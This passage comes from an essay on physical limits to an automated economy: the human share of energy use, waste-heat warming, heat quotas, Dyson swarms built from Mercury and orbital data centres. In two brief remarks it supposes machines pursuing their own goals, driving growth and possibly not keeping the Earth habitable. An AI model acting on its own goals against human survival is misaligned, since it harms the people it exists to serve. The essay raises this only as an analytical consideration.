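| Minimal solar system and its factories | 16 days | Modelled, using unbuilt technology |

### The human share over time

Suppose that machine use starts at the 55 gigawatts of today's data centres and doubles every year, while people go on using 20 terawatts. After n years,

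human share = 20 / (20 + 0.055 × 2^n)

People would still use 92% of the energy after five years, about a quarter after ten and 1% after fifteen. Machine use would pass today's total after 8.5 doublings, leaving people with half. After about 17 doublings, machines would use 6,000 terawatts, as much as Binder's panels would produce if they covered all the world's land. Even if the planet could shed the heat, this would take more of several elements than today's reserves hold.

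The next table repeats the calculation with machine use doubling every five years, as the IEA expects for data centres, and with different paths for people's use. Where people's use grows, it rises by 1.4% a year. The 100 terawatts in some rows is the rich-world budget for 10 billion people.

| Machine use doubles every | People's use | Machines overtake people after | Machines use 6,000 terawatts after | Human share by then |
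|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Stays at 20 terawatts | 8.5 years | 17 years | 0.3% |
| Year | Grows slowly from 20 terawatts | 8.7 years | 17 years | 0.4% |
| Year | 100 terawatts | 11 years | 17 years | 1.6% |
| 5 years | Stays at 20 terawatts | 42 years | 84 years | 0.3% |
| 5 years | Grows slowly from 20 terawatts | 47 years | 84 years | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 100 terawatts | 54 years | 84 years | 1.6% |

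Slower doubling delays the fall in the human share of energy use by decades but has much less effect on how far that share eventually falls. Even at the rich-world budget, people would use under 2% of the energy by the time machines used 6,000 terawatts.

The starting point is artificial, since today's data centres can't build anything. Counting only the 24 gigawatts or less in AI-focused centres would make every date that assumes yearly doubling at least 1.2 years later. But once robots could do all the work, the whole existing economy could help build more of them, so early growth might be faster. If Binder's transition model applied to the whole world and people's energy use stayed level, machines would use as much energy as people within about five years of full automation.

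These shares count none of the machines' energy as people's, even where the machines serve them.

### What could slow growth down

Chips may be the hardest thing to make quickly. Shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment already limit the growth of data centres, and the IEA expects them to persist, according to Asianet Newsable. Binder, posting as djbinder, replies that chipmaking is too small a part of the economy's physical capital to hold back growth, and that building more chip factories could make up for long lead times. He concedes that his data might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain, and agrees that growth could be considerably slower if it needed a thousand times more.

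More factories can compensate for delays only up to a point. If new equipment starts working only after a delay, the growth rate becomes

g = k × e^(−g × delay)

where k is the growth rate without the delay. Take Binder's 1.15 a year and suppose that everything takes two years to build. The growth rate falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from seven months to 18. Making all the machines twice as productive would then raise the growth rate only to 0.64. Most equipment takes far less than two years to make, so this is a severe case, but it shows why a few slow industries could matter so much.

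Some tasks might also be hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks in that time, even with machines that kept improving. Better machines help little when people still do the remaining tasks at the old pace.

Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones that remain. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. If energy use grew in proportion, that economy would use only about 400 terawatts. Today's human energy use would be 5% of that, and the rich-world budget would be 25%. Machines would have to take over nearly all the remaining tasks as well for the human share to become tiny.

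Permits and politics could delay growth even where the technology works. A two-year wait for permits would slow growth as much as a two-year wait for equipment. Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can now supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves regulatory delays out of its fastest estimates and assumes that builders match the shortest construction times ever achieved.

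In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that restrictions would not last, because a country that allowed robots would soon become much richer and better armed than one that didn't. That seems plausible for rivals that distrust each other, but it is a political prediction that we can't test with input-output tables. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview, thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

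No large economy has ever doubled in a year, which is another reason for doubt. Binder answers that a shortage of workers held past economies back. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. This explains why past growth is a poor guide to an economy without workers, but other causes could still slow such an economy, including any that nobody has noticed because labour ran short first.

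Finally, growth depends on demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so this demand could support at least three doublings. New products and personal services might support several more. After that, growth would depend on arms races, owners who reinvest to stay ahead of their rivals, or machines with their own goals.

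Growth driven by human demand would not shrink the human share of output. In one of Binder's examples, the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. The flow of goods and services to people doubles at the same rate, so people continue to receive half the output.

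## How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A chip turns its electricity into heat at once, and a train does so as it brakes and pushes through the air. The planet can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. 80,000 Hours considers waste heat the hardest physical limit to engineer around for a fast-growing economy on Earth.

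### The Earth's energy balance

About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth, averaged over the whole surface and over day and night. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the other 238 watts. Its temperature holds steady when it sends an equal amount back into space as infrared radiation. If more energy arrives than leaves, the surface warms until the two match again.

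The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which they match. It states that the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero at −273°C. A surface that becomes 1% hotter therefore radiates about 4% more. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, apply this to a planet with industry on it. In slightly simplified form, their balance is

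absorbed sunlight + added heat = s × σ × T^4

where T is the surface temperature, σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and s is the share of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes through the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases hold s to about 0.61. Solving for temperature gives

T = [(absorbed sunlight + added heat) / (s × σ)]^(1/4)

With no added heat, T is 288 kelvins (15°C), roughly the Earth's actual average. Without a greenhouse effect, s would be 1 and the average would be −18°C.

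People now use 20 terawatts of energy, or 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. The greenhouse gases and other pollution that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat is therefore a trivial cause of global warming now, although it noticeably warms large cities.

### Which energy adds heat

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. Power beamed from solar panels in orbit also adds heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. It adds only a little over one watt for each watt delivered, since most of the conversion losses happen in space.

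Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they can also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on pale desert that reflects 30 of them, and a panel laid over it reflects only 10. The site now absorbs 90 watts instead of 70. All 90 eventually become heat, including the 20 that the panel first turns into electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds a watt of heat, about as much as power beamed from space. A panel that converted 40% of the light would add only half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. The open sea is darker than most panels, so even today's panels might cool the planet slightly there.

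If solar panels covered enough of the Earth, they could warm it substantially by reflecting slightly less sunlight than the surface beneath them. Shulman's million watts per person would need panels over a quarter of the planet. If half of the incoming sunlight reached those panels, each ten-percentage-point drop in reflectivity would add about 4 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth.

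Wind and hydroelectric power also use energy that is already moving through the climate, so they add little or no heat directly.

### The three budgets in degrees

If all 10,000 terawatts of the lavish budget were new heat, they would add about 20 watts per square metre. That is about five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds 3.9 watts per square metre according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*.

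For 20 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of about 6 degrees, from 288 to 294 kelvins. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, puts the same simple response at 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree, which gives almost the same answer.

The real warming would be greater, because the Earth gets worse at shedding heat as it warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Ice melts and exposes darker ground or sea, and changes in clouds probably add to the warming. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. At 3 degrees, the Earth sheds only about 1.3 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming, instead of 3.2.

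If waste heat works in roughly the same way, the lavish budget would warm the Earth by about 15 degrees, with a range of 12 to 20. Even these figures may be too low, since Forster and colleagues expect the feedbacks to strengthen as the planet warms.

| Energy use, if all of it is new heat | Terawatts | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
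| Basic budget | 5 | 0.01 | 0.003°C | 0.007°C |
| World energy use today | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| Rich-world budget | 100 | 0.2 | 0.06°C | 0.15°C |
| Rich-world budget and 1,000 helpers each at 20 watts | 300 | 0.6 | 0.2°C | 0.45°C |
| Lavish budget | 10,000 | 20 | 6°C | 15°C |

Ten billion people could live like Americans with hardly any effect on the world's temperature, provided their energy produced no carbon emissions. The lavish budget of 10,000 terawatts of electricity would be catastrophic if it came from fusion or beamed power. Today's fission reactors would be worse still, because they would release 30,000 terawatts of heat to deliver that much electricity.

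Waste heat can also be much more intense locally than the global average. If machines using 100 terawatts were all in Texas, they would release about 145 watts per square metre there, more than half as much as the average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

### How long growth could last

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before waste heat made its planet uninhabitable. They take three danger points from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 degrees of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet would start to lose its oceans to space.

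They find that if energy use grows by 1% a year, the Earth becomes dangerously hot within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which they date to about 1800. Energy use has grown by around 2% a year since then, which has already used up a good part of that time. The next table starts from today's 20 terawatts and applies their formula, which leaves out feedbacks. It assumes that all the energy is new heat.

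| Warming | Total energy use | Reached at 1% growth | Reached at 15% growth | Reached if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 10,000 terawatts | 630 years | 42 years | 9 years |
| 12°C | 22,000 terawatts | 700 years | 47 years | 10 years |
| 42°C | 88,000 terawatts | 840 years | 56 years | 12 years |
| 85°C (boiling point) | 220,000 terawatts | 930 years | 62 years | 13 years |

The rate of growth matters far more than the exact limit. Balbi and Lingam point out that producing a tenth as much waste heat would change their results only modestly. It would delay reaching the limit by about 230 years at 1% annual growth, but by little more than three years in an economy that doubled every year.

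The column for 15% growth comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). The paper defines a "Kelvin limit" as the point when waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C, and calculates that the world would reach it in 67 years. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if industry moved into space, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Two of their choices are questionable. They apply 15% growth to all the energy the world uses, though that is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. If only the 55 gigawatts that data centres use now grew at that rate, the limit would come nearly 40 years later. Their figure of 67 years also fits a planet that starts at −18°C, the Earth's temperature without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 15°C halves the heat needed to reach boiling point, but brings the date forward by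 only about five years, because at 15% growth energy use doubles in less than five years.

The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before it reached boiling point, so 67 years is an upper bound. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin. When the air is so hot and humid that sweat stops evaporating, even a healthy person resting in the shade will overheat and die within hours. Heatwaves would create these conditions in many places while the global average temperature was still far below body temperature.

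With feedbacks included, using about 8,000 terawatts would warm the Earth by 12 degrees, and Shulman's economy would use 10,000. If the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, it would be enough to cause one degree of extra warming after 23 years and 12 degrees after 40.

Warming would lag behind the heat that causes it, because the oceans warm slowly. Forster and colleagues estimate that if carbon dioxide rose steadily by 1% a year, the Earth would have warmed by 1.8 degrees when the concentration doubled, out of an eventual 3. In four years, an economy that doubled every year would go from producing enough heat to eventually warm the Earth by one degree to producing enough to warm it by 15. The later doublings might happen before people had measured enough warming to recognize that the first was a mistake.

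### One heat allowance for people and machines

Each degree of warming that people are willing to accept allows about 670 terawatts of new heat, or somewhere between 500 and 800 given the uncertainty about feedbacks. Everything on Earth that runs on fuel or on beamed power has to share this allowance, whether it heats a home or trains a robot. If each watt used adds one watt of heat, then

smallest possible human share = (N × p) / heat allowance

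For one degree of warming, the basic budget would use 0.7% of the allowance and the rich-world budget 15%. Adding 1,000 efficient helpers per person would bring the total to 45%. The lavish budget would use 15 times the whole allowance. The economy's power use on Earth would have to stop growing at 670 terawatts, however fast it could otherwise grow, and the human share would stop falling at that point.

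Solar panels on dark surfaces loosen this limit because they add so little heat, but area then limits the economy. Even if Binder's panels covered all the world's land, the rich-world budget would take nearly 2% of their output. An economy that stayed on Earth could therefore make the human share small, at least if people lived modestly, but could not reduce it to one part in a million.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air would enlarge the allowance. Offsetting the whole effect of people's past emissions would make room for about 1,400 terawatts. Balbi and Lingam mention blocking sunlight with reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. Blocking 1% of sunlight would make room for another 1,200 terawatts, so the lavish budget would require blocking about 8%, but crops and solar panels would lose that light too.

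### Moving industry off the planet

Shulman expects the heat limit to make energy-intensive work move into space. With too many nuclear power plants, he says, "eventually the oceans would boil". Computing would be the easiest work to move, because only its results have to come back. He adds that a rich society could choose to leave the oceans and wild places alone by doing this work in space, where there is little nature to disturb.

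Launching a data centre into orbit releases heat, so Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that the data centre must run long enough to save the Earth at least as much heat. That should not be difficult, because a Falcon 9 burns roughly 380 gigajoules of kerosene for each tonne it puts into low orbit, and a tonne of equipment drawing 20 kilowatts would use that much energy in about seven months.

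A bigger difficulty is that the heat limit alone gives companies no reason to move to space. A company that builds another terawatt of fusion plants on Earth keeps all the profit, while everyone shares the warming, which would be less than two thousandths of a degree. It would have reason to move only if space were cheaper or if somebody made it pay for its heat. Cheap sunlight in orbit might attract many industries, but companies that make heavy goods for people on Earth would probably want to stay near their customers.

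### Who would enforce the limit

Shulman compares the problem to climate change and suggests that states might receive quotas or credits for releasing heat, divided by population, past economic contribution, or some mixture of the two. If the global limit were 670 terawatts, the United States would receive about 28 terawatts in proportion to its population, but about 100 in proportion to its present share of energy use. Dividing the limit equally among 10 billion people would give each of them 67 kilowatts, which they could use themselves or rent to the machines' owners. The heat limit would then make ordinary people rich, whereas many of them would get very little if quotas were based on past output.

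Cheating would be hard to hide, because satellites can detect the heat from a large power station and inspectors could count the plants. But it would be easy to dispute, because measurements of the planet's total heat are too uncertain to settle the matter. Forster and colleagues put the Earth's energy imbalance between 2006 and 2018 at 0.79 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of 0.27 either way. Across the Earth's surface, that uncertainty amounts to about 140 terawatts, more than the entire rich-world budget.

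The stronger obstacle is rivalry between states. Like Binder, Shulman expects it to weaken restrictions on growth, and a heat quota would face the same pressure. A government that feared its rivals might accept a few tenths of a degree of warming to double its industry before they did. Most of the ocean also lies outside any country's territory, which would leave plenty of room for power plants that no national law covered. Shulman thinks the great powers could agree to grow more slowly if they negotiated early and could verify compliance, but he doubts that they would hold growth back much.

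A treaty on waste heat would have one advantage over a treaty on carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after a factory closes, but machines stop producing heat when they are switched off, and the planet then gradually cools. If other countries could make a violator switch off its plants, much of the harm could still be undone.

This assumes that people make the decisions. They would have strong reason to keep the Earth cool enough to survive on, even if they found it hard to cooperate. Machines pursuing their own goals might not have that reason, because chips can work at temperatures well above body temperature.

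## From the Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output

Heat limits what an economy can do on Earth, so anyone who puts the human share at one part in a billion must be assuming that most of the economy is in space, where there is far more sunlight.

### How much sunlight there is

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Above the atmosphere, each square metre that faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts, so

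sunlight the Earth intercepts = π × (6.371 × 10^6)^2 × 1,361 = 1.74 × 10^17 watts

or 174,000 terawatts. A sphere has four times the area of its disc, which is why the average over the whole surface is only about 340 watts per square metre.

The Sun shines equally in all directions. An imaginary sphere around it at the Earth's distance, 150 million kilometres, therefore receives the same 1,361 watts on every square metre, and its area is 2.81 × 10^23 square metres. Multiplying the two gives

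the Sun's output = 2.81 × 10^23 × 1,361 = 3.83 × 10^26 watts

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. In one second, the Sun gives off as much energy as the world would use in 600,000 years at the present rate.

Writers on the far future often label these levels with the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to classify any civilisations astronomers might detect according to their power use. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its whole galaxy.

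Type I is a less useful label because its meaning has changed. Kardashev originally defined it as roughly what the world used at the time, about 4 terawatts, as quoted in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024). By that standard, humanity passed Type I long ago. Later writers took Type I to mean all the power available to a planet. A follow-up paper, *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025), puts that at 3 × 10^23 joules a year, or about 10,000 terawatts, which happens to be the total for the lavish budget. If Type I means all the sunlight that falls on the planet, the figure is 174,000 terawatts.

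### The three budgets at each level

The table gives the human share for 10 billion people at four levels of energy supply.

| Energy supply | Basic (5 terawatts) | Rich-world (100 terawatts) | Lavish (10,000 terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World use today, 20 terawatts | 25% | 500% | 50,000% |
| Solar panels on all land, 6,000 terawatts | 0.08% | 1.7% | 170% |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth, 174,000 terawatts | 0.003% | 0.06% | 6% |
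| The Sun's whole output, 3.83 × 10^26 watts | 1.3 × 10^-14 | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 2.6 × 10^-11 |

Only the basic budget fits within the energy the world uses now. If Binder's panels covered all the land, the rich-world budget would take only a small share of their output, but the lavish budget would still exceed the total. The panels would also leave no land for farms or forests.

The row for all sunlight reaching the Earth gives an unattainable upper limit, because it counts light before anyone captures it. On Shulman's assumptions, panels covering the whole planet would supply about 35,000 terawatts, and the lavish budget would use 29% of that.

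Every share in the last row is tiny. If the Sun's output were divided equally among 10 billion people, each would have 1,900 times as much power as the whole world uses now. If each person's 1,000 helpers used a kilowatt each instead of 20 watts, the lavish share would only double, which hardly matters at this level. The human share would be large only if people found uses for energy that grew along with the supply.

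The hopeful argument does not depend on an economy that surrounds the Sun. The lavish budget would be only one-thousandth of an economy that used 10^19 watts, which is one part in 38 million of the Sun's output.

### Forty-four doublings

Going from today's 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output means multiplying energy use by 1.9 × 10^13, or doubling it about 44 times. The two right-hand columns show how long this would take at 2% growth a year, roughly the recent historical rate, and in an economy that doubled every year.

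| Level | Doublings from today | At 2% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8 | 290 years | 8 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 460 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,500 years | 44 years |

Kardashev assumed that humanity's energy use would grow by 1% a year, and he saw no reason why growth should slow much. At that rate, he expected it to match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars 2,600 years after that.

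Growth at these rates would have to end soon after the last row. The next doubling would require a second star like the Sun. The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so even a signal could not reach it within the year that an annually doubling economy would have.

### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Smith (2022), in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, concludes that separate satellites would work better than the solid shell many people imagine. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, also choose a swarm. They mainly study whether a civilisation could colonise other galaxies, and the swarm would power the launches.

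They would build it from Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's average distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Turning half of Mercury's mass into mirrors would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which could beam the power elsewhere.

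Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power launches material into space. The rest is used to refine the material or is lost. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors and that turning it into working collectors takes five years.

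Each batch of collectors then powers the launch of a larger one. The first square kilometre would receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, and 0.3 gigawatts of that would go into launching material. Launching takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so this would lift 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material would make about 680 square kilometres of collectors, so the second batch could grow hundreds of times faster than the first.

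Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would leave in the last four years. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

The five-year delay therefore limits the pace much more than energy does. With Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, the formula for growth with construction delays gives a doubling time of about eight months, close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy on the Earth. If processing took ten years instead of five, the swarm would double every 15 months and the whole project would take roughly 55 years. Armstrong and Sandberg seem right that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works.

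### Whether the machinery would melt

Heat limits how fast Mercury can be taken apart, because the power that launches material from the planet also heats it. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvins, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at about 4,000. The builders would reach that limit about two decades into the project, and taking the rest of the planet apart would take decades to millennia longer than the original estimate.

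The delay depends on how hot the surface can get. At 2,000 kelvins, Mercury can radiate about 7 × 10^19 watts. Even if the launchers turned only half of their energy into heat, dismantling the whole planet would take around 850 years.

But a swarm probably doesn't need half a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. Iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre. If we allow ten times as much for the struts, mirrors for the whole swarm would use about 1% of Mercury's mass. Lifting it would take only about 14 years at the same temperature, though the heat engines would add to the mass. The objection makes 31 years for the whole of Mercury look much too short, but it matters less for a light swarm.

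A smaller swarm would be even easier to build. At Mercury's distance, a swarm supplying 10^19 watts would need 3.3 billion square kilometres of collectors, six and a half times the Earth's surface area. Even at the full 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the collectors would weigh 13 trillion tonnes, about twelve times the mass of everything people had made and were still using in 2020. Making them would take a huge amount of manufacturing but use a negligible fraction of Mercury's mass.

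### What nobody has tried

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They assume machines can do any task that people can, including building more factories. They also think a government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury with something like today's technology, at great expense.

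No machine has yet worked on Mercury's surface, no factory can copy itself from raw rock, and no electromagnetic launcher has put anything into orbit. Nobody has beamed useful power from a solar orbit to a planet or built mirrors from material mined in space. A swarm would need all these technologies to work together for decades with almost no human help. An estimate of 31 years, calculated to the nearest day, is more precise than its assumptions justify.

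The collectors would also need constant steering to avoid one another. Project Dyson (2026) reports the astronomer Lacki's estimate that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. Grouping the collectors in rings at different distances from the star would delay collisions within each ring, but only for tens of thousands of years. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block the Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

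### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to plan a very modest version of this, with solar-powered AI chips orbiting the Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. It described them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

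The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must start launching by November 2033, have 100,000 satellites in orbit two years later and reach half a million by November 2038, according to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*. Amazon, which has a rival satellite business, has suggested that launching the full number could take centuries. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) notes that humanity has launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. SpaceX may also not intend to launch the full number, since operators sometimes request more satellites than they plan to launch, according to Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026).

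Space Connect reports SpaceX's calculation that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts each year. That is nearly twice what all the world's data centres use now. SpaceX hopes Starship, its largest rocket, will eventually carry 200 tonnes per flight, so launching a million tonnes would take 5,000 flights a year, or one every hour and three-quarters. SpaceX also thinks it could eventually add a terawatt a year, which would take a flight every ten and a half minutes.

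These totals would level off, because satellites wear out. If they lasted five years, as Mediasat expects of SpaceX's next communications satellites, launching 100 gigawatts a year would keep 500 gigawatts running. That would be 2.5% of the world's present energy use but about a millionth of a billionth of the Sun's output, so it would be a first step towards Type II only in the loosest sense.

Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, is more cautious. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes clusters of satellites that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun hardly ever sets. A solar panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. The paper's example cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometre of its centre, some only 100 to 200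 metres apart, so that lasers can carry data between them fast enough for large AI models.

Whether this makes sense depends on launch costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate that at $200 per kilogram, launching satellites like SpaceX's current ones would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt they supply. Power for American data centres costs $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt. But launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. At those prices, launching the satellites would cost $6,000 to $12,000 a year per kilowatt. The Google researchers think the price could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if Starship flew around 180 times a year and costs kept falling with experience as they have so far.

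Their figures also suggest that SpaceX is optimistic about weight. If satellites last five years, $810 a year at $200 per kilogram implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. That is 50 kilowatts per tonne, half of what SpaceX assumes, and it excludes the weight of the data centre's chips.

Cooling is another difficulty, because satellites have no surrounding air or water to carry heat away and have to radiate it. Each square metre of a black panel at 60°C radiates about 700 watts from each side. A gigawatt data centre would therefore need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, compared with about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. This is physically possible, but the radiators and the pipes that carry heat to them add weight. Google's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) still lists cooling among the significant engineering challenges,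 together with reliability and fast links to the ground.

Radiation looks more manageable. When Google's researchers fired protons at one of the company's AI chips, the memory began to malfunction only after nearly three times the dose they expect over five years in orbit. Radiation can also cause undetected errors in calculations. The researchers think the error rate would be acceptable for answering users' requests, but they are less sure about training new models, where an error could spread.

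There is still very little AI hardware in space. Google launched its first prototype on 1 October 2026, with four AI chips and up to 1 kilowatt of solar power. It can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). At the end of October it generated a haiku. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that the start-up Starcloud had already run an advanced AI chip in orbit in late 2025. Data centres on the ground use about 55 million times as much power as Google's satellite.

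Even if these projects succeed, they will stay far below the levels in the table. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the orbits they favour have room for terawatts of computing. That could be comparable to the world's present energy use, but it is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A larger economy in space would have to spread into higher orbits or around the Sun, and would probably need material from somewhere with weaker gravity than the Earth's.

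### Futures that stop growing

All of this assumes that somebody will want to keep expanding. Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption when they imagined the Earth in 1,000 years, as a guide to what astronomers might look for around other stars. They listed possible political, economic, social and technological conditions, removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, and developed the rest into ten scenarios. Society is still growing in only four of them. In three it is stable and has stopped growing, in two it has collapsed into a stable state, and in one it alternates between growth and collapse.

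The follow-up paper gives each scenario's yearly energy use. The next table converts these figures to terawatts and adds the share of each that 10 billion people would use on the rich-world budget.

| Scenario | Farthest reach | Terawatts | Rich-world share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | Earth | 1 | 10,000% |
| Restoration | Earth | 10 | 1,000% |
| Golden Age | Neptune | 25 | 400% |
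| Ouroboros | The Moon | 60 | 160% |
| Big Brother is Watching | Neptune | 60 | 160% |
| Out of Eden | Edge of the solar system | 60 | 160% |
| Transhumanism | Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune | 95 | 105% |
| Wild West | Asteroid belt | 250 | 40% |
| Sword of Damocles | Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune | 630 | 16% |
| Deus Ex Machina | Edge of the solar system | 320,000 | 0.03% |

In seven of the ten scenarios, there would not be enough energy for everyone to have the rich-world budget. That budget would be a tiny share of the energy used only in Deus Ex Machina, and even that economy uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Spreading through space doesn't necessarily take much more energy. In Golden Age, people or their machines can reach Neptune, but they use only about a third more energy than the world does today.

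These scenarios are not forecasts, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues give no probabilities. Rapid growth in only one in ten scenarios doesn't imply a 10% chance of it, because the list depends on which combinations they judged consistent. They made these judgments themselves after the AI model Claude had drafted arguments for and against each pairing.

The low figures also require restraint over a very long time. At 1% a year, energy use would grow about 20,000-fold in a millennium. In Sword of Damocles, the scenario with the second-highest energy use, it grows 33-fold, an average of 0.35% a year. If even one country or group of machines kept increasing its energy use by 1% a year while everyone else's stayed constant, it would eventually use far more than the rest of the world combined. Binder's argument that rivalry defeats restrictions on growth applies here too, though rivalries could end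 within 1,000 years.

Past growth in energy use is an unreliable guide to future growth. The follow-up paper notes that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7% a year in his 1975 projections because recent data suggested it, whereas more recent analyses put growth at about 2%. At 7%, humanity would match the Sun's output in about 450 years, and at 2% in about 1,500. If growth stopped at the 250 terawatts of Wild West, humanity would never match the Sun's output, and giving everyone the rich-world budget would take two-fifths of that 250 terawatts.

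## What it costs to keep the Earth habitable

The three budgets count only the energy people use, but people also depend on the sunlight that keeps the oceans liquid, drives the rain and feeds every forest and field. The Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity now uses. Counting that sunlight raises the human share of the Sun's output from 2.6 × 10^-13 under the rich-world budget to 4.5 × 10^-10.

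People could not give up much of this light. If the Earth received 1% less, it would absorb 2.4 watts per square metre less and eventually cool by almost 2 degrees, assuming the same feedbacks as for waste heat. Losing 3% would cool it by about 5 degrees, close to the temperature difference between the last ice age and today.

In principle, people could survive on a ruined planet in sealed shelters with electric light and factory-made food. Judging by the earlier estimates, that might take 20 terawatts for 10 billion people, about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth receives. Keeping people alive therefore takes far less energy than preserving the Earth as they know it.

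### A gap for the Earth

To see how large a gap a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to leave for the Earth, suppose for now that the Sun is a single point. The Earth then takes up this fraction of the sphere around it:

gap = (Earth's radius / Earth's distance from the Sun)² / 4 = 4.5 × 10^-10

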